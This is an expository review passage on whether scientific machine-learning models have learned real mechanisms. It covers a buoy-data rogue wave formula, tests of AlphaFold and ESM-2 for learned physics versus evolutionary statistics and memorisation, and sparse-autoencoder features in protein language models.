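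In *Machine-Guided Discovery of a Real-World Rogue Wave Model*, Häfner, Gemmrich and Jochum (2023) used more than 700 years of recordings from 158 buoys off the coasts of the United States and its territories, covering 1.4 billion waves. They divided the waves into groups of 100 and noted whether the largest in each group was a rogue wave. This left 12.9 million examples containing more than 100,000 rogue waves.

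They chose the inputs by causal reasoning. From earlier research, they drew a diagram of the processes that might cause rogue waves, such as waves that overlap by chance, interactions between steep waves, and waves that break. For each process, they picked measurable properties of the sea through which it would act. They also restricted how the inputs could combine. In the version they finally chose, the log odds of a rogue wave are

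$$f_1(r)+f_2(\varepsilon,\sigma_\theta,\sigma_f,\tilde D)+b$$

where $f_1$ and $f_2$ are parts of a small network and $b$ is a constant. The crest-trough correlation $r$ measures how closely the depth of a trough tends to match the height of the crest next to it. The other inputs are the steepness of the waves $\varepsilon$, the spread of their directions $\sigma_\theta$, a measure of how their energy is distributed over different frequencies $\sigma_f$, and the water depth relative to the wavelength $\tilde D$.

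### Looking for causes that hold in every sea

If a network has learned real causes, the relationship it finds should be the same in winter and summer, or in deep and shallow water, whereas an accidental correlation may change. The researchers therefore retrained each network separately on 14 subsets of the data and measured how much its predictions changed.

They compared 24 networks with different inputs. Networks with more inputs usually predicted better, but their predictions changed more from one subset to another. They chose a compromise with a prediction score of 6.06 and an instability of 11.3. The best-scoring network reached 6.60 but had an instability of 17.0. A network without $r$ or a similar measure scored −0.13, slightly worse than guessing the average rate for each subset.

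A relationship can pass this test without being causal. If all the buoys distort steep waves in the same way, the distortion will appear in every subset. Häfner and colleagues acknowledge this risk and say they didn't have enough data on local winds, currents and the shape of the seabed.

### The formula

They then used symbolic distillation, the method behind Cranmer and colleagues' dark matter formula, on the whole network. PySR produced a list of formulas, and they chose one by hand. They required it to contain all five inputs and at least two terms with steepness, because steepness acts through more than one process. The result is

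$$P=\exp\Big[-12+3.8r-\tfrac12\ln\sigma_\theta+66\varepsilon^2-\sqrt{\varepsilon}-\frac{0.23\,\varepsilon}{\tilde D\,\sigma_f}\Big]$$

where $P$ is the probability that a given wave is a rogue wave and $\sigma_\theta$ is in radians.

For example, in a sea with $r=0.88$, $\varepsilon=0.008$, $\sigma_\theta=0.227$ (13 degrees), $\sigma_f=0.14$ and $\tilde D=0.6$, the terms add up to −8.02, which gives a probability of 3.3 in 10,000. With a wave every ten seconds, that is about one rogue wave every eight hours. This sea is among the riskiest in the data, and in others the probability can be as low as 1 in 100,000. The formula estimates the level of risk but cannot predict when a rogue wave will arrive.

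The part with $r$ is a rediscovery. In a theory that Tayfun published in 1990, the logarithm of the probability is $-16/(1+r)$, which is close to $-12+4r$ when $r$ is near 1. The term for the spread of directions has no direct counterpart in existing quantitative theory, so it is the best candidate for something new. Its exact form is uncertain, because it grows without limit as the waves approach a single direction, which is unphysical. Häfner and colleagues suggest replacing it with $(1-\sigma_\theta)/(1+\sigma_\theta)$, which stays finite and differs from the original term by only about 5% between 20 and 90 degrees. The data support the claim that a narrow spread increases the risk, but are not enough to determine which formula describes it.

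Of the steepness terms, the researchers connect $66\varepsilon^2$ with known interactions between steep waves, and the last term with the physics of shallow water, though they think the last term may be incomplete. They suspect that $-\sqrt{\varepsilon}$ reflects either breaking waves or a fault in the buoys' measurements. This term matters little in deep water, where it and the $\varepsilon^2$ term together reduce the risk by at most 11%.

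### Against existing theory

Häfner and colleagues compared the network and the formula with four theoretical distributions, using data from buoys left out of training. Both did better than all four distributions in every subset except one, made up of certain shallow-water seas. The network was slightly better than the formula throughout. The formula's probabilities were also realistic, with the odds typically off by about 15%.

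Two of the four theories ignore $r$ and greatly overestimate the number of rogue waves, so it is easy to outperform them. Tayfun's theory is a stronger baseline, but nobody had adjusted its constants to these buoys, whereas the researchers fitted the formula to a network trained on the buoys' data. One of the 24 networks, like Tayfun's theory, used only $r$, but it could learn any relationship between $r$ and the risk. It scored 4.51 on the validation data, about three-quarters of the chosen network's 6.06. So most of the chosen network's predictive power comes from a variable that theorists had already identified, and the other four inputs add the rest.

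The researchers also write that their model can generalise to unseen physical regimes. The test buoys were in new places, but the training data included summer and winter, deep and shallow water, and the other conditions they list. A stricter test would, for example, exclude all shallow-water data from training and then check whether the formula still works in shallow water.

Häfner and colleagues also did not run an existing forecast for comparison. The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) publishes a rogue wave forecast, which resembles one of the theories that ignore $r$. They are confident that their formula could improve on it. This seems likely, but a real forecast would have to use predicted sea conditions instead of measured ones, and errors in those predictions could reduce the formula's advantage.

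### How much the wave network contributed

The researchers chose the candidate inputs, limited how those inputs could interact and decided what the formula had to contain. The network turned millions of yes-or-no observations, nearly all of them "no", into smooth probabilities that PySR could fit. It also showed that steepness increases the risk in deep water and reduces it in shallow water, probably because steep waves break there. The researchers did not run symbolic regression directly on the observations, so it is unclear whether the network was necessary.

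The formula approximately meets level 1, since it closely follows the network's behaviour, and it meets level 2 on the unseen buoys. It only partly meets level 3, because the test buoys belong to the same measuring programme as the training buoys and may share their faults.

Another group's research gives some support to the physical explanation. One theory holds that rogue waves arise mainly from modulational instability, in which small irregularities in a series of waves grow until one wave becomes very large. In the network comparison, the usual measure of this effect predicted the risk poorly, as several earlier studies had also found. Nautilus reports that Fedele and colleagues reached a similar conclusion from 27,500 half-hour records taken over 18 years in the North Sea. They found that rogue waves form when several large waves line up, and that ordinary nonlinear effects then add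 15% to 20% to the height. This agrees with the importance of $r$ and steepness in the formula, but it does not test the formula's numbers. Records like these could test those numbers, particularly if they came from a different kind of sensor, which would also help show whether the $-\sqrt{\varepsilon}$ term describes the sea or the way buoys measure it.

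## Whether protein models have learned physics or evolutionary statistics

Proteins, like dusty plasma and ocean waves, behave in ways that are hard to derive from basic laws. A protein is a chain of amino acids, which come in 20 common types, that folds into a three-dimensional shape. Biophysicists know which forces act on the chain and generally assume it settles into the shape with the lowest free energy. But that energy is hard to calculate accurately, and the chain has too many possible shapes to try them all.

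AlphaFold2, which DeepMind released in 2021, predicts many protein structures about as accurately as experiments determine them. This may be partly because it has learned a good approximation of how a protein's energy depends on its structure, in which case researchers could try to extract that approximation and learn biophysics from it. *Neural spectroscopy of AlphaFold2 reveals encoded protein conformational landscapes* (2026) argues that, if so, the network's 93 million parameters are worth studying for their own sake. But AlphaFold2 may instead rely on statistics about how proteins evolve, which could make it just as accurate on most natural proteins even if it has not learned much physics.

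### Two ways to predict a contact

Suppose four species have their own versions of a made-up protein, with one letter for each amino acid:

| Species | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | M | K | L | V | E | G |
| B | M | K | I | V | E | A |
| C | M | E | L | V | K | A |
| D | M | E | I | V | K | G |

Biologists call such a table a multiple sequence alignment, and each amino acid in a protein chain a residue. Positions 2 and 5 always change together, so that where one has K, the other has E. Positions 3 and 6 also vary, but independently of the rest. This suggests that residues 2 and 5 touch in the folded protein, because a mutation in one would then favour a matching mutation in the other. The tendency of residues in contact to change together across related proteins is called coevolution. Four sequences could show such a pattern by chance, so real alignments often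 contain thousands.

A program that uses coevolution does not need any information about what K and E are, whereas one that uses physics could infer from species A alone that they attract, because K carries a positive charge and E a negative one.

If someone put K at both positions, the physical program would calculate that the two positive charges repel each other, which should weaken the contact. The other program would still have the alignment, in which positions 2 and 5 change together, and would probably still predict the contact.

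The two accounts usually lead to the same predictions for natural proteins, because evolution preserves contacts for physical reasons. *AI for Biologists* (2026) notes that protein language models, which learn to predict missing amino acids in sequences, group amino acids by charge and by how strongly they avoid water, although the models are not given these properties. A model could learn such groups just by counting which amino acids replace each other, so even knowledge of amino acid chemistry does not settle which account is right.

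A structure model could also have stored the structures it saw in training and return one of them when a sequence looks familiar, which would be simpler than using physics or coevolution. To separate physics, coevolution and memory, researchers need proteins for which the three would lead to different predictions.

### Contacts inside a language model

ESM-2 is a protein language model that takes one sequence at a time, without an alignment. It is a transformer, so its attention heads assign a weight to every pair of positions. Rao and colleagues had shown that a simple model can predict contacts from the attention weights of such networks. ESM-2 includes such a model, the contact head, which researchers trained on proteins with known structures. Because of this training, the contact head's success does not show exactly how much the language model had learned from sequences alone.

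Zhang, Wayment-Steele and colleagues (2024), in *Protein language models learn evolutionary statistics of interacting sequence motifs*, therefore developed a method that uses no known contacts, the categorical Jacobian. They replace each residue in a sequence with each of the 20 amino acids in turn and record how the model's predictions change everywhere else:

$$J_{ia,jb}=f_{jb}(x^{i\to a})-f_{jb}(x)$$

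Here $x$ is the original sequence, $x^{i\to a}$ is the same sequence with amino acid $a$ at position $i$, and $f_{jb}$ is the model's score for amino acid $b$ at position $j$. In the made-up protein, one entry would be how much changing position 2 from K to E raises the score for K at position 5. For a protein of 256 residues, the calculation covers 5,120 substitutions and produces a table of about 26 million entries.

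After centring the table and making it symmetrical, Zhang and colleagues reduce it to one number per pair of positions:

$$c_{ij}=\sqrt{\sum_{a,b}J_{ia,jb}^2}$$

They subtract from each $c_{ij}$ the product of its row and column totals divided by the total of the whole table. This lowers the score of pairs that stand out only because one of the positions affects every position. The pairs that still score highest are the predicted contacts.

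An ordinary Jacobian uses gradients, which measure the effect of tiny changes to the input. In ESM-2, such changes barely affected the output and gave worse contact maps than replacing the whole amino acid, as the categorical Jacobian does. Ranking inputs by gradient attribution, as the knot researchers did, may therefore be unreliable. *Detecting and quantifying overparametrization in RNA language models with REDIAL* reports that even the categorical Jacobian gives noisy results on RNA language models.

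Zhang and colleagues tested the method on 1,431 proteins with known structures, counting only contacts between residues more than 24 positions apart. For a protein with $L$ residues, an average of 80% of the $L/2$ highest-scoring pairs were real contacts, compared with 87% for the contact head and 67% for a standard linear model of coevolution fitted to an alignment for each protein. ESM-2 had learned only from sequences, while the structures came from laboratory experiments, so the contacts reach level 3, but they are a rediscovery because the structures were already known.

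### Physics or a library of motifs?

A model that had learned physics would also respond when a mutation breaks a contact, so accurate contacts don't show whether ESM-2 has learned physics or evolutionary statistics. Applied to the linear model, the categorical Jacobian returns exactly that model's table of coevolution, so Zhang and colleagues could compare this table directly with the one from ESM-2. The two became more alike as ESM-2 grew, up to a plateau that began at about 150 million parameters. Earlier work had also found that ESM-2 predicts a protein's structure better when its training data contain more of the protein's relatives, which a physical model should not need.

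To find out how ESM-2 stores this information, the researchers took two 11-residue segments that touch in the folded protein and hid the rest of the sequence. They then gradually revealed the neighbouring residues and checked when the contact head predicted the contact again. For segments whose centres lay 50 to 100 positions apart, the contact head recovered half of the contacts once 22 residues were visible on the outer side of each segment. Revealing neighbours was about 2.5 times as effective as revealing the same number of residues at random. ESM-2 therefore does not need to see the whole protein, as it would if it had to identify the protein's family first.

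The contacts often returned suddenly. In a bacterial protein that binds starch, ESM-2 predicted no contact between two helices when 13 neighbours were visible on each side, but predicted the full contact with 14. Of the contacts at this distance that returned, 76% made most of their recovery when a single residue appeared. Zhang and colleagues conclude that ESM-2 stores statistics about pairs of short sequence patterns, called motifs, and looks up a pair when it detects both motifs. The sudden recoveries fit this explanation well, but the researchers acknowledge that they do not rule out that ESM-2 also detects whole folds, since a long enough stretch of neighbours might identify the fold.

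The researchers also estimate how much storage such a library would need. Storing every pairwise statistic for 20,000 protein families would take about 260 billion numbers, but keeping only around four contacts per residue would take about 4 billion. ESM-2 improves little beyond about 3 billion parameters. The match is suggestive, but it depends on rough assumptions, and a model need not use one parameter per statistic.

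Another test used 18 isoforms, alternative versions of a protein that a cell makes from the same gene, each missing part of a folded region. One isoform of myoglobin, the protein that stores oxygen in muscle, lacks two helices. ESMFold, which predicts structures from ESM-2's activations, folded the remainder as though the helices were still there, deviating from the normal protein by only 0.81 ångströms, less than the width of an atom. That shape would expose a water-avoiding surface, so the protein probably would not fold that way. AlphaFold2 made a similar prediction, with a deviation of 0.49 ångströms. Nobody has determined the real shapes of these isoforms, so the evidence against both models is strong but indirect.

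The motif account is partly at level 1. Zhang and colleagues changed ESM-2's input and showed that its predictions change as they should if the account is correct, but they did not find the motif library inside the network or remove an entry from it.

### The case for a learned energy function

Sergey Ovchinnikov, a co-author of that study, had earlier argued that AlphaFold2 does contain something like physics. Roney and Ovchinnikov (2022) proposed in *State-of-the-Art Estimation of Protein Model Accuracy Using AlphaFold* that it has learned an approximate energy function but cannot search all possible shapes for the minimum. Coevolution in the alignment brings it close to the right shape, and the energy function guides it the rest of the way. They use "energy" to mean any score that is best near the true structure and generally tracks how likely a sequence is to take a given shape, so it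 need not be a physical energy in the strict sense.

If this is right, AlphaFold2 should be able to judge a proposed structure without an alignment. Roney and Ovchinnikov tested this with decoys, which are candidate structures of varying quality for proteins whose true structure is known. AlphaFold2 can use the structure of a related protein, called a template, as a starting point, so they supplied each decoy as a template along with the target's sequence. They left out the alignment, the decoy's amino acid letters and most of its side chains (the parts that differ between amino acids), so that the template contained little information beyond the decoy's shape.

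AlphaFold2 then produced its own structure and two estimates of its accuracy, known as pLDDT and pTM. The researchers scored each decoy by

$$\text{score}=\text{pLDDT}\times\text{pTM}\times\text{TM}(\text{decoy},\text{output})$$

The last factor is the TM-score, which measures how similar two structures are on a scale from 0 to 1. Two structures that score above 0.5 usually have the same overall fold. The factor is there because AlphaFold2 rates its own output, which may differ from the decoy.

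The main dataset had thousands of decoys for each of 133 proteins. The table gives the average rank correlation between each method's scores and the decoys' true quality, and the average TM-score of the decoy that each method ranked first.

| Method | Rank correlation | Quality of top choice |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaFold2, without alignments | 0.925 | 0.933 |
| DeepAccNet, a network trained to judge structures | 0.831 | 0.917 |
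| Rosetta's hand-designed energy function | 0.760 | 0.901 |

When AlphaFold2 had neither an alignment nor a template, its own predictions for these proteins averaged only 0.408, so it could recognise good structures that it could not find. In a second test, on proteins from the blind structure-prediction contest CASP14, its scores also picked better candidates than every method entered in the contest's ranking category. *Progress and Bottlenecks for Deep Learning in Computational Structure Biology* reports that many of the more successful ranking methods in a later round used pLDDT or a slight modification of it, although some independent methods also did well.

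Roney and Ovchinnikov then used the score to search for structures. One copy of AlphaFold2 generated a structure, a second copy scored it, and the program adjusted the first copy's input to raise the score. The search clearly improved the predictions for 50 of 123 proteins, but it sometimes got stuck on a wrong structure.

These results are good evidence that AlphaFold2 can assess how well a sequence fits a shape without coevolution in its input, and they reach level 2. But memorisation could explain some of them. Given a decoy, the network might retrieve a similar structure from training and return it with high confidence. The low score without templates shows that it could not retrieve these structures from the sequence alone, but it might still match a rough copy to one of them. In addition, most decoys are wrong, so ranking them well requires only a score that is highest near one correct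 structure. A physical energy function should also be able to compare two correct structures.

### Proteins with two folds

Some proteins, called fold switchers, have two very different stable structures. Chakravarty, Schafer and colleagues (2024) tested AlphaFold on 92 of them in *AlphaFold predictions of fold-switched conformations are driven by structure memorization*. They reasoned that AlphaFold should find both structures if it had learned folding energies. They generated more than 280,000 predictions with AlphaFold3 and several versions of AlphaFold2, some using methods designed to produce alternative structures.

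Together, these found both folds for 32 of the 92 proteins, although both structures of nearly all of them had probably been in the training data. Missing coevolution explains only some of the failures. An earlier method had detected coevolution for both folds in the alignments of 56 proteins, and AlphaFold2 still missed one fold in 35 of these. The researchers also tested seven proteins whose second structure was not in the training data. After about 280,000 more predictions, they counted only one of the seven as a success. Five of the seven were distant relatives of a protein whose two forms were probably both in the training data, and the success was the one whose switching region most resembled that protein's.

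Finding a second fold requires a search, and Roney and Ovchinnikov never claimed that AlphaFold2 could search well. Chakravarty and colleagues tested their idea more directly by supplying both known structures and ranking them with Roney and Ovchinnikov's method. It ranked the lower-energy fold first only 50% of the time, no better than chance. This is strong evidence that AlphaFold2 hasn't learned a precise energy function. It could still have learned a rough one, because the two folds may differ little in energy, and which one is more stable can depend on temperature or a binding partner. A useful comparison would be how often a conventional energy function ranks the same pairs correctly.

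The best case for memory is RfaH, a bacterial protein. While RfaH is inactive, one end forms a bundle of helices. When it binds to the machinery that copies genes, that end refolds into a sheet. Given the whole sequence and an alignment, AlphaFold2 first predicted the sheet, then changed it to helices as it repeatedly fed its prediction back in. Chakravarty and colleagues see the change as a sign of memory, since the alignment still supported the sheet. But a learned energy function could have the same effect by moving the prediction from the shape suggested by coevolution toward the stable one, which for the whole inactive protein is helical.

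To separate the two explanations, they next gave AlphaFold2 only the sequence of the end piece, with no alignment, and allowed it a single pass. In the laboratory, this piece folds into the sheet on its own, but AlphaFold2 predicted helices in all 25 attempts. Coevolution cannot explain this, because there were no related sequences, and a correct energy function would have favoured the sheet. The helical form was probably in the training data, so memorisation is the most likely explanation. The researchers found similar signs in a few other proteins, which shows that AlphaFold2 sometimes relies on memorisation but not how often it does so for ordinary proteins.

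Changing the network's training data is a cleaner way to test for memorisation. In *AlphaFold2's training set powers its predictions of fold-switched conformations*, Schafer and Porter (2024) used CFold, a version of the AlphaFold2 network trained on fewer structures, to predict the conformations of eight fold switchers from six families. They attribute AlphaFold2's success on some of these proteins to its training set. The same approach would suit the decoy experiment, since a network trained without a family of folds could not have memorised them.

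### Ruining a binding site

AlphaFold3 and similar networks, called co-folding models, also predict where small molecules attach to a protein. *Investigating whether deep learning models for co-folding learn the physics* (Masters, Mahmoud and Lill, 2025) tested four of them by disrupting the site where a molecule binds. Its main example was CDK2, an enzyme that binds ATP, the molecule that supplies cells with energy. ATP is negatively charged, and positively charged residues help hold it in place.

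In three separate tests, researchers replaced the 11 residues that touch ATP with glycine, the smallest amino acid; with phenylalanine, a bulky one that should fill the pocket; and with amino acids opposite in size and polarity to the originals. They also simulated the forces between atoms to estimate how often ATP would stay bound.

| New residues | Chance that ATP is bound, in the simulation | Predictions of the co-folding models |
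|---|---|---|
| None | 61% | All four place ATP roughly correctly |
| Glycine | 42% | All four keep ATP in about the same position |
| Phenylalanine | 0% | Two leave ATP entirely in the pocket, and the other two still favour that area |
| Opposite properties | 0% | ATP mostly stays in the original site, often overlapping with other atoms |

The glycine result is weak evidence against the models, because ATP could still bind to the protein's backbone and often stayed in place in the simulation. The other two replacements are better tests, since ATP never stayed bound in the simulation. The models' training data included CDK2 with ATP, but the result was much the same for MEK1, an enzyme the data did not include. Three of the four models predicted MEK1's binding correctly at first and barely changed their predictions when its binding site was altered. Masters and colleagues then ran AlphaFold3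 on 285 protein–molecule pairs. With each type of replacement, more than half of the molecules it had originally placed correctly stayed where they were.

The models did respond to some changes. In another enzyme, the researchers gradually blocked the groups on a glucose molecule that form bonds with the protein. AlphaFold3 moved the glucose out of its pocket gradually as the changes accumulated. Chai-1, another model, moved it out after the first change, although it stayed bound 81% of the time in the simulation. A stronger response therefore didn't necessarily mean that a model's predictions were more physically realistic.

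Masters and colleagues plausibly suggest that this happens because changing a few residues hardly affects the search for related sequences and structures, so most of the models' input stays the same. The test therefore shows that evolutionary information can outweigh an obvious physical conflict, but the networks may still contain some physics that is too weak to override the alignment. A useful follow-up would be to also change the alignment so that the related sequences no longer support the old site.

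*Evaluating generalization in protein–ligand cofolding methods* tested co-folding models on unaltered proteins and found that their accuracy correlates strongly with the similarity of test cases to their training data. *Early-Enrichment Hit Discovery via Reversible-Work c(t) Estimation in Metadynamics (CTMD)* reports a related problem with Boltz-2, a newer model that also estimates whether a molecule binds. Boltz-2 matched or beat a computationally intensive physical calculation on one protein but did worse than a basic docking program on another. It tended to do better when the molecules that bind resembled ones in its training data. These correlations do not show how the models make their predictions, but a model that calculated forces should depend less on familiar examples.

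### AlphaFold3 with damaged sequences and alignments

In *Adversarial Sequence Mutations in AlphaFold and ESMFold Reveal Nonphysical Structural Invariance* (2026), Feldman, Brogi and Skolnick took 200 structures published after AlphaFold3's training data ended and replaced residues throughout the proteins with amino acids chosen to disrupt the fold. With 40% of the residues replaced, AlphaFold3 still predicted the original fold for single-chain proteins on average. Nobody made these mutants in a laboratory, and some might fold normally, but it is hard to believe most would.

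AlphaFold3 was about as insensitive on proteins without close relatives in its training data as on proteins with them. This is evidence against simple memorization of sequences, but not against memorization of structures. Its confidence was higher when the training data contained a structure similar to the correct one (correlation of 0.39 for single chains). This is modest evidence of memorization, because common folds may be easier to predict for other reasons.

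ESMFold, which does not use alignments, responded much more strongly to the mutations. This could suggest that it has learned more physics, but Zhang and colleagues' account, that ESM-2 no longer recognises the motifs once enough residues have changed, explains the result just as well.

In the same study, AlphaFold3 identified the best of its own five candidate structures only about 25% of the time, compared with 20% for a random choice. The five candidates are usually almost identical, though, and a wrong choice lowered the TM-score by only about 0.01 on average. This is consistent with the decoy results, because AlphaFold's confidence can separate good structures from bad ones and still be a poor guide to small differences.

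In *AlphaInterp*, Feldman and Skolnick (2026) studied what the alignment contributes to AlphaFold3 by running the model on 400 proteins and recording its activations at four points. Linear probes for contacts between residues improved from a balanced accuracy of 0.64 to 0.70, where guessing scores 0.5. But probes barely predicted how exposed each residue is to water, with an $R^2$ of at most 0.09. Exposure to water is central to protein folding, so one might expect an energy function to represent it, though a linear probe could easily miss that representation.

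They also copied the activations for pairs of residues from a protein that AlphaFold3 predicts very well into proteins it predicts poorly, and its distance estimates became more certain. So those activations affect its certainty. But the result is weak evidence about whether AlphaFold3 has learned physics, because the component that estimates distances takes the activations as direct input and should therefore give estimates that fit the protein they came from.

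Removing the alignments was more informative. The average TM-score fell from 0.94 to 0.54. But accuracy stayed mostly intact until the researchers had removed more than 99% of the sequences, which left about 47 per protein. In a smaller test on 61 proteins, ten randomly chosen relatives brought accuracy close to that of the full alignment. Ten close relatives, with more than 80% of their residues identical to the target's, hardly helped, and sequences from unrelated proteins did not help at all.

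This result does not fit a simple coevolution account. Ten sequences are far too few to work out which of a protein's many thousands of residue pairs change together. AlphaFold3 probably uses the relatives to identify the protein's general fold, and fills in the rest from what it learned in training. Feldman and Skolnick compare it to an advanced fold-recognition system, which seems the best description of their results. What it learned could still include some physics, because knowledge of typical folds and a rough energy function would both help to complete the structure.

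*Neural spectroscopy of AlphaFold2* argues for a more hopeful view. It changes the weights in the part of AlphaFold2 that processes alignments, and takes the different structures this produces as a sign that the network has learned more than one shape per protein. That may be true, but a network that had memorised several related structures could also produce them. Researchers could test between these explanations by checking whether the alternative shapes match experiments on proteins whose second structure was not in the training data.

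### Has anyone learned new biophysics?

None of this work has produced a new biophysical law or mechanism. Biologists used coevolution to predict contacts before protein language models existed. ESM-2 made the predictions more accurate and removed the need for an alignment, but it relies on the same principle. AlphaFold has predicted a great many structures that biologists did not have, but these predictions do not explain why a protein folds as it does.

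If AlphaFold2 has an energy function, nobody has yet expressed it in terms a biophysicist could understand. Researchers could try symbolic distillation, for example by fitting a formula to how the score changes as two charged residues move apart in a template. They would then have to test the formula on measurements outside AlphaFold2's training data, such as how much a mutation destabilises a protein.

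Some evidence suggests that AlphaFold's scores relate to real energies. *Successful prediction of LC8 binding to intrinsically disordered proteins* found that they correlate with experimental measurements of how strongly various protein segments bind to LC8. This supports the scores at level 3 for one binding partner. The study concludes that AlphaFold has learned an energy function, but that this function probably resembles the natural one only near its minima, where the protein is already close to a stable shape. That would explain why AlphaFold ranks decoys well. Such a function would not help much with an unfolded protein or a ruined binding site, where the physics matters most.

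Known physics can still improve on the networks' predictions. *The physical foundation beneath protein generative modeling* (2026) describes an analysis of 3,766 proteins that researchers had designed to bind to a target and then tested in the laboratory. Adding a physics-based score to the structure models' confidence scores improved predictions of which designs would bind. This suggests that the confidence scores don't capture all the relevant physics.

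## Interpretable features in protein models and the search for unknown biology

Even if protein language models mostly store evolutionary statistics, those statistics could reflect biology that nobody has described. Evolution tends to preserve the parts of a protein that matter, so a pattern that recurs across many proteins may mark a binding site that biologists have missed. Several groups have looked for such patterns by training sparse autoencoders on the models' activations and interpreting the resulting features.

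### From a feature to a biological label

In *InterPLM*, Simon and Zou (2024) studied the smallest version of ESM-2, which has 8 million parameters and six layers that each compute 320 activations per residue. They trained autoencoders with 10,240 features on each layer, using 5 million protein sequences.

Simon and Zou labeled the features using Swiss-Prot, a database in which experts record what biologists know about each protein, often down to single residues. They turned its entries into 433 concepts, such as types of zinc finger or active site, and checked which features were active on the residues annotated with each concept.

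For example, feature 7653 in the fourth layer is active on two residues in each tyrosine recombinase domain, a section of certain enzymes that cut and rejoin DNA. In the test proteins, it was never active outside such a domain. But the domain is hundreds of residues long, so the feature covered only 1.1% of the labelled residues. A residue-by-residue count would make it look like a failure, although it found the domain in all 45 proteins that have one. Simon and Zou therefore calculate precision ($P$) by residue and recall ($R$) by domain:

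$$P=\frac{\text{active residues with the label}}{\text{all active residues}},\quad R=\frac{\text{labelled domains with an active residue}}{\text{all labelled domains}},\quad F_1=\frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

This change raises the feature's $F_1$ from 0.02 to 1. Simon and Zou count a feature as interpretable if its $F_1$ for some concept is above 0.5 in two separate sets of 25,000 proteins.

By this rule, up to 2,548 features per layer were interpretable, compared with at most 46 of ESM-2's neurons. The features covered up to 143 concepts and the neurons 15. A revised version of the paper appeared in *Nature Methods* in 2025. *From conservation scores to language models* (Bulloni, Vescio and colleagues, 2026), a review of methods for interpreting genetic variants, gives the revised version's count as 2,309 features, with the same 46 neurons and 143 concepts.

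The counts of 2,548 features and 46 neurons make the autoencoder look better than it is, because each layer has 32 times as many features as neurons. In the best layer, about 25% of the features passed, compared with 14% of the neurons. The increase from 15 concepts to 143 is better evidence that the autoencoder separates concepts that single neurons mix together. An autoencoder trained on a copy of ESM-2 with shuffled weights found none of these concepts, so finding them depends on what ESM-2 learned.

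The rule is also lenient. A feature that activates at least once in every labelled domain can pass even if almost two-thirds of its active residues lie elsewhere. Three features received the label "TonB-dependent receptor beta barrel", a tube-shaped structure in the outer membrane of bacteria. One, with an $F_1$ of 0.998, is specific to these receptors. The other two, with scores of 0.793 and 0.611, respond to beta barrels in general. Someone who read only the labels would think all three features meant the same thing.

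The well-matched features reach level 3 as rediscoveries, because ESM-2 learned only from sequences and people compiled the labels separately. However, database curators infer many labels from a protein's similarity to better-studied proteins, so not every label is a separate observation.

### Descriptions written by language models

Simon and Zou report that less than 20% of features across layers can be labeled with Swiss-Prot concepts. To describe more features, they gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet a table of proteins that activate a feature to different degrees, along with the proteins' database entries. Claude wrote a description, then used it to predict the feature's highest activation in other proteins. Across 1,200 features, the median correlation between the predicted and actual values was 0.72.

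Claude also had the database entries for the new proteins, including their names and families. A good prediction therefore shows that the description identifies the right kind of protein, but the feature could still activate on residues other than those the description mentions.

Gujral, Bafna and colleagues (2025) used Claude similarly in *Sparse autoencoders uncover biologically interpretable features in protein language model representations*. According to MIT's *Researchers glimpse the inner workings of protein language models*, they asked it to compare the features with each protein's known function, family and location in the cell, and to describe the matches in plain English.

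The share of features that researchers can label depends heavily on the method. In *Interpretable enzyme function prediction via sparse autoencoder features of ESMC* (2026), GPT-5 described all 16,384 features of an autoencoder for ESMC, a newer protein language model. *RumiFold* (2026) used a fixed rule to compare the same number of features from a different model with more than 9,000 known concepts, and labelled only 13.7% of the features. The gap probably comes more from the methods than the models, because a language model can write a description of almost anything, while a fixed rule leaves a feature unlabelled if no known concept matches it.

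### Protein families and larger models

In *From Mechanistic Interpretability to Mechanistic Biology*, Adams, Bai and colleagues (2025) trained autoencoders on a version of ESM-2 with 650 million parameters. They found that many features are specific to one protein family, meaning the feature's activation alone identifies the family's members with an $F_1$ above 0.7. One feature activates strongly on the central helix of beta-lactamases, enzymes that break down penicillin, and only weakly on similar helices in other proteins.

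Other features represent structure in detail. ESM-2 has several features for helices, including one for the start of a helix and one for helices buried inside the protein. According to Zhang and colleagues, ESM-2 looks up pairs of short motifs. The family-specific features suggest that it also represents which family a protein belongs to.

Adams and colleagues found more such features when they enlarged the dictionary or allowed fewer features to be active at once, so the number of these features is not a fixed property of ESM-2.

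In *Towards Interpretable Protein Structure Prediction with Sparse Autoencoders*, Parsan, Yang and Yang (2025) extended the method to the 3-billion-parameter version of ESM-2, whose activations ESMFold uses to predict protein structure. With dictionaries of equal size, their autoencoders matched 233 of 476 Swiss-Prot concepts in this model, compared with 72 or 95 in the smallest ESM-2 model, depending on the type of autoencoder. Larger models seem to contain many more recognisable concepts.

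Parsan and colleagues also checked how much information the features lose. ESMFold normally uses every layer of ESM-2, but they gave it only layer 36, rebuilt from the autoencoder's features. On 17 proteins, its predictions deviated from the experimental structures by 3.2 ångströms on average, compared with 3.1 for the normal version and 15.1 with no input from ESM-2. The features keep most of the information that ESMFold needs, at least for these proteins.

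### Useful features with no known function

A feature that nobody can name may still help predict something biologists care about. Adams and colleagues trained linear probes on the features to predict properties such as the temperature at which a protein unfolds and its location in the cell. For whole-protein properties like these, they averaged each feature over all the protein's residues. The probes did about as well as probes on ESM-2's ordinary activations, with the advantage that each weight belongs to a feature a biologist can inspect.

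Some features with large weights correspond to parts of the sequence that biologists already knew to affect heat stability or location. Adams and colleagues suggest that features without a known function may play a role in unknown mechanisms. They built a viewer, InterProt, to help specialists look for an explanation. It lines up the proteins that activate a feature most and colours the active residues on their structures.

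A large weight is weak evidence of a mechanism. The unfolding temperatures come from 48,000 proteins in 13 species. If some species live in hotter conditions than others, a feature could predict heat stability by marking proteins from those species rather than anything that stabilizes them. Adams and colleagues kept similar sequences from appearing in both the training and test sets, which prevents the probe from relying on close relatives, but differences between species could still affect its predictions. The predictions are at level 2, and the proposed mechanisms have not yet reached any level.

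*Mechanistic interpretability of fine-tuned protein language models for nanobody thermostability prediction* looks for stabilising residues in a narrower group of proteins, the small antibody fragments called nanobodies. It adapts a protein language model to predict their melting temperatures, then trains an autoencoder on the adapted model. Features associated with high melting temperatures correspond to known stabilising elements, such as disulfide bonds, and to previously uncharacterised residues. A laboratory could test one of these residues by replacing it and measuring whether the nanobody melts at a lower temperature.

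### Finding labels that are missing from a database

If a feature is active on a protein that lacks the matching label, either the feature is wrong or the database is incomplete. Simon and Zou give three examples that they think point to gaps in Swiss-Prot.

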